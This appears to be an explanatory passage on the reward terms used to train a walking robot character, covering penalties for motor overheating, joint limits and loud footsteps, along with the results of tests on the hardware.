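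A penalty for exceeding 80 °C would come too late to teach the policy much. Temperature builds up over tens of seconds, and with ordinary discounting a penalty that far away counts for practically nothing. Müller and colleagues therefore penalise heating too fast for the current temperature. There is no penalty as long as

$$\dot T \le 0.312\,(80 - T).$$

At 70 °C the motor can warm by up to 3.1 degrees per second without penalty, while at 80 °C any warming is penalised. According to the heating formula, these limits correspond to torques of about 3.3 newton metres at 70 °C and 1.9 at 80 °C. The torque limit falls as the motor heats up with use and recovers as it cools when idle, much like fatigue. The policy can plan for this because it observes each motor's temperature.

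The team tested this by having Olaf look up while slowly turning his head. Without the temperature term, the neck motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, and they stopped the test to protect the motor. With the term, Olaf repeated the movement for an hour, and the motor averaged 77.3 °C in the last minute. As the motor got hot, the policy brought the head closer to level, which took extra torque at first but less afterwards. By the end, the joints were off their targets by an average of 0.14 radians (8 degrees), so Olaf looked up slightly less than the animators wanted.

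The joint limits work the same way. The closer a joint gets to a safety margin just before its stop, the more slowly it may move toward that margin without penalty. By contrast, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's penalty of 100 applies only once the joint is out of range.

Another term deals with noise, since loud robotic footsteps spoil the character. The simulator doesn't model sound, so the team penalised sudden changes in each foot's vertical speed:

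$$-\sum_{\text{feet}} \min\big(\Delta v_z^2,\ \Delta v_{\max}^2\big)$$

The penalty is capped because the physics engine can produce enormous jumps in speed when a foot touches the ground, and a few of these would disrupt training. In a five-minute run on the real robot, the penalty lowered the average sound level by 13.5 decibels, or about 22 times less sound power. It also removed a small dip that the animators had put in the middle of each step. The researchers added the penalty for the sake of the character, but they expect the softer footfalls to reduce wear and make the robot last longer.
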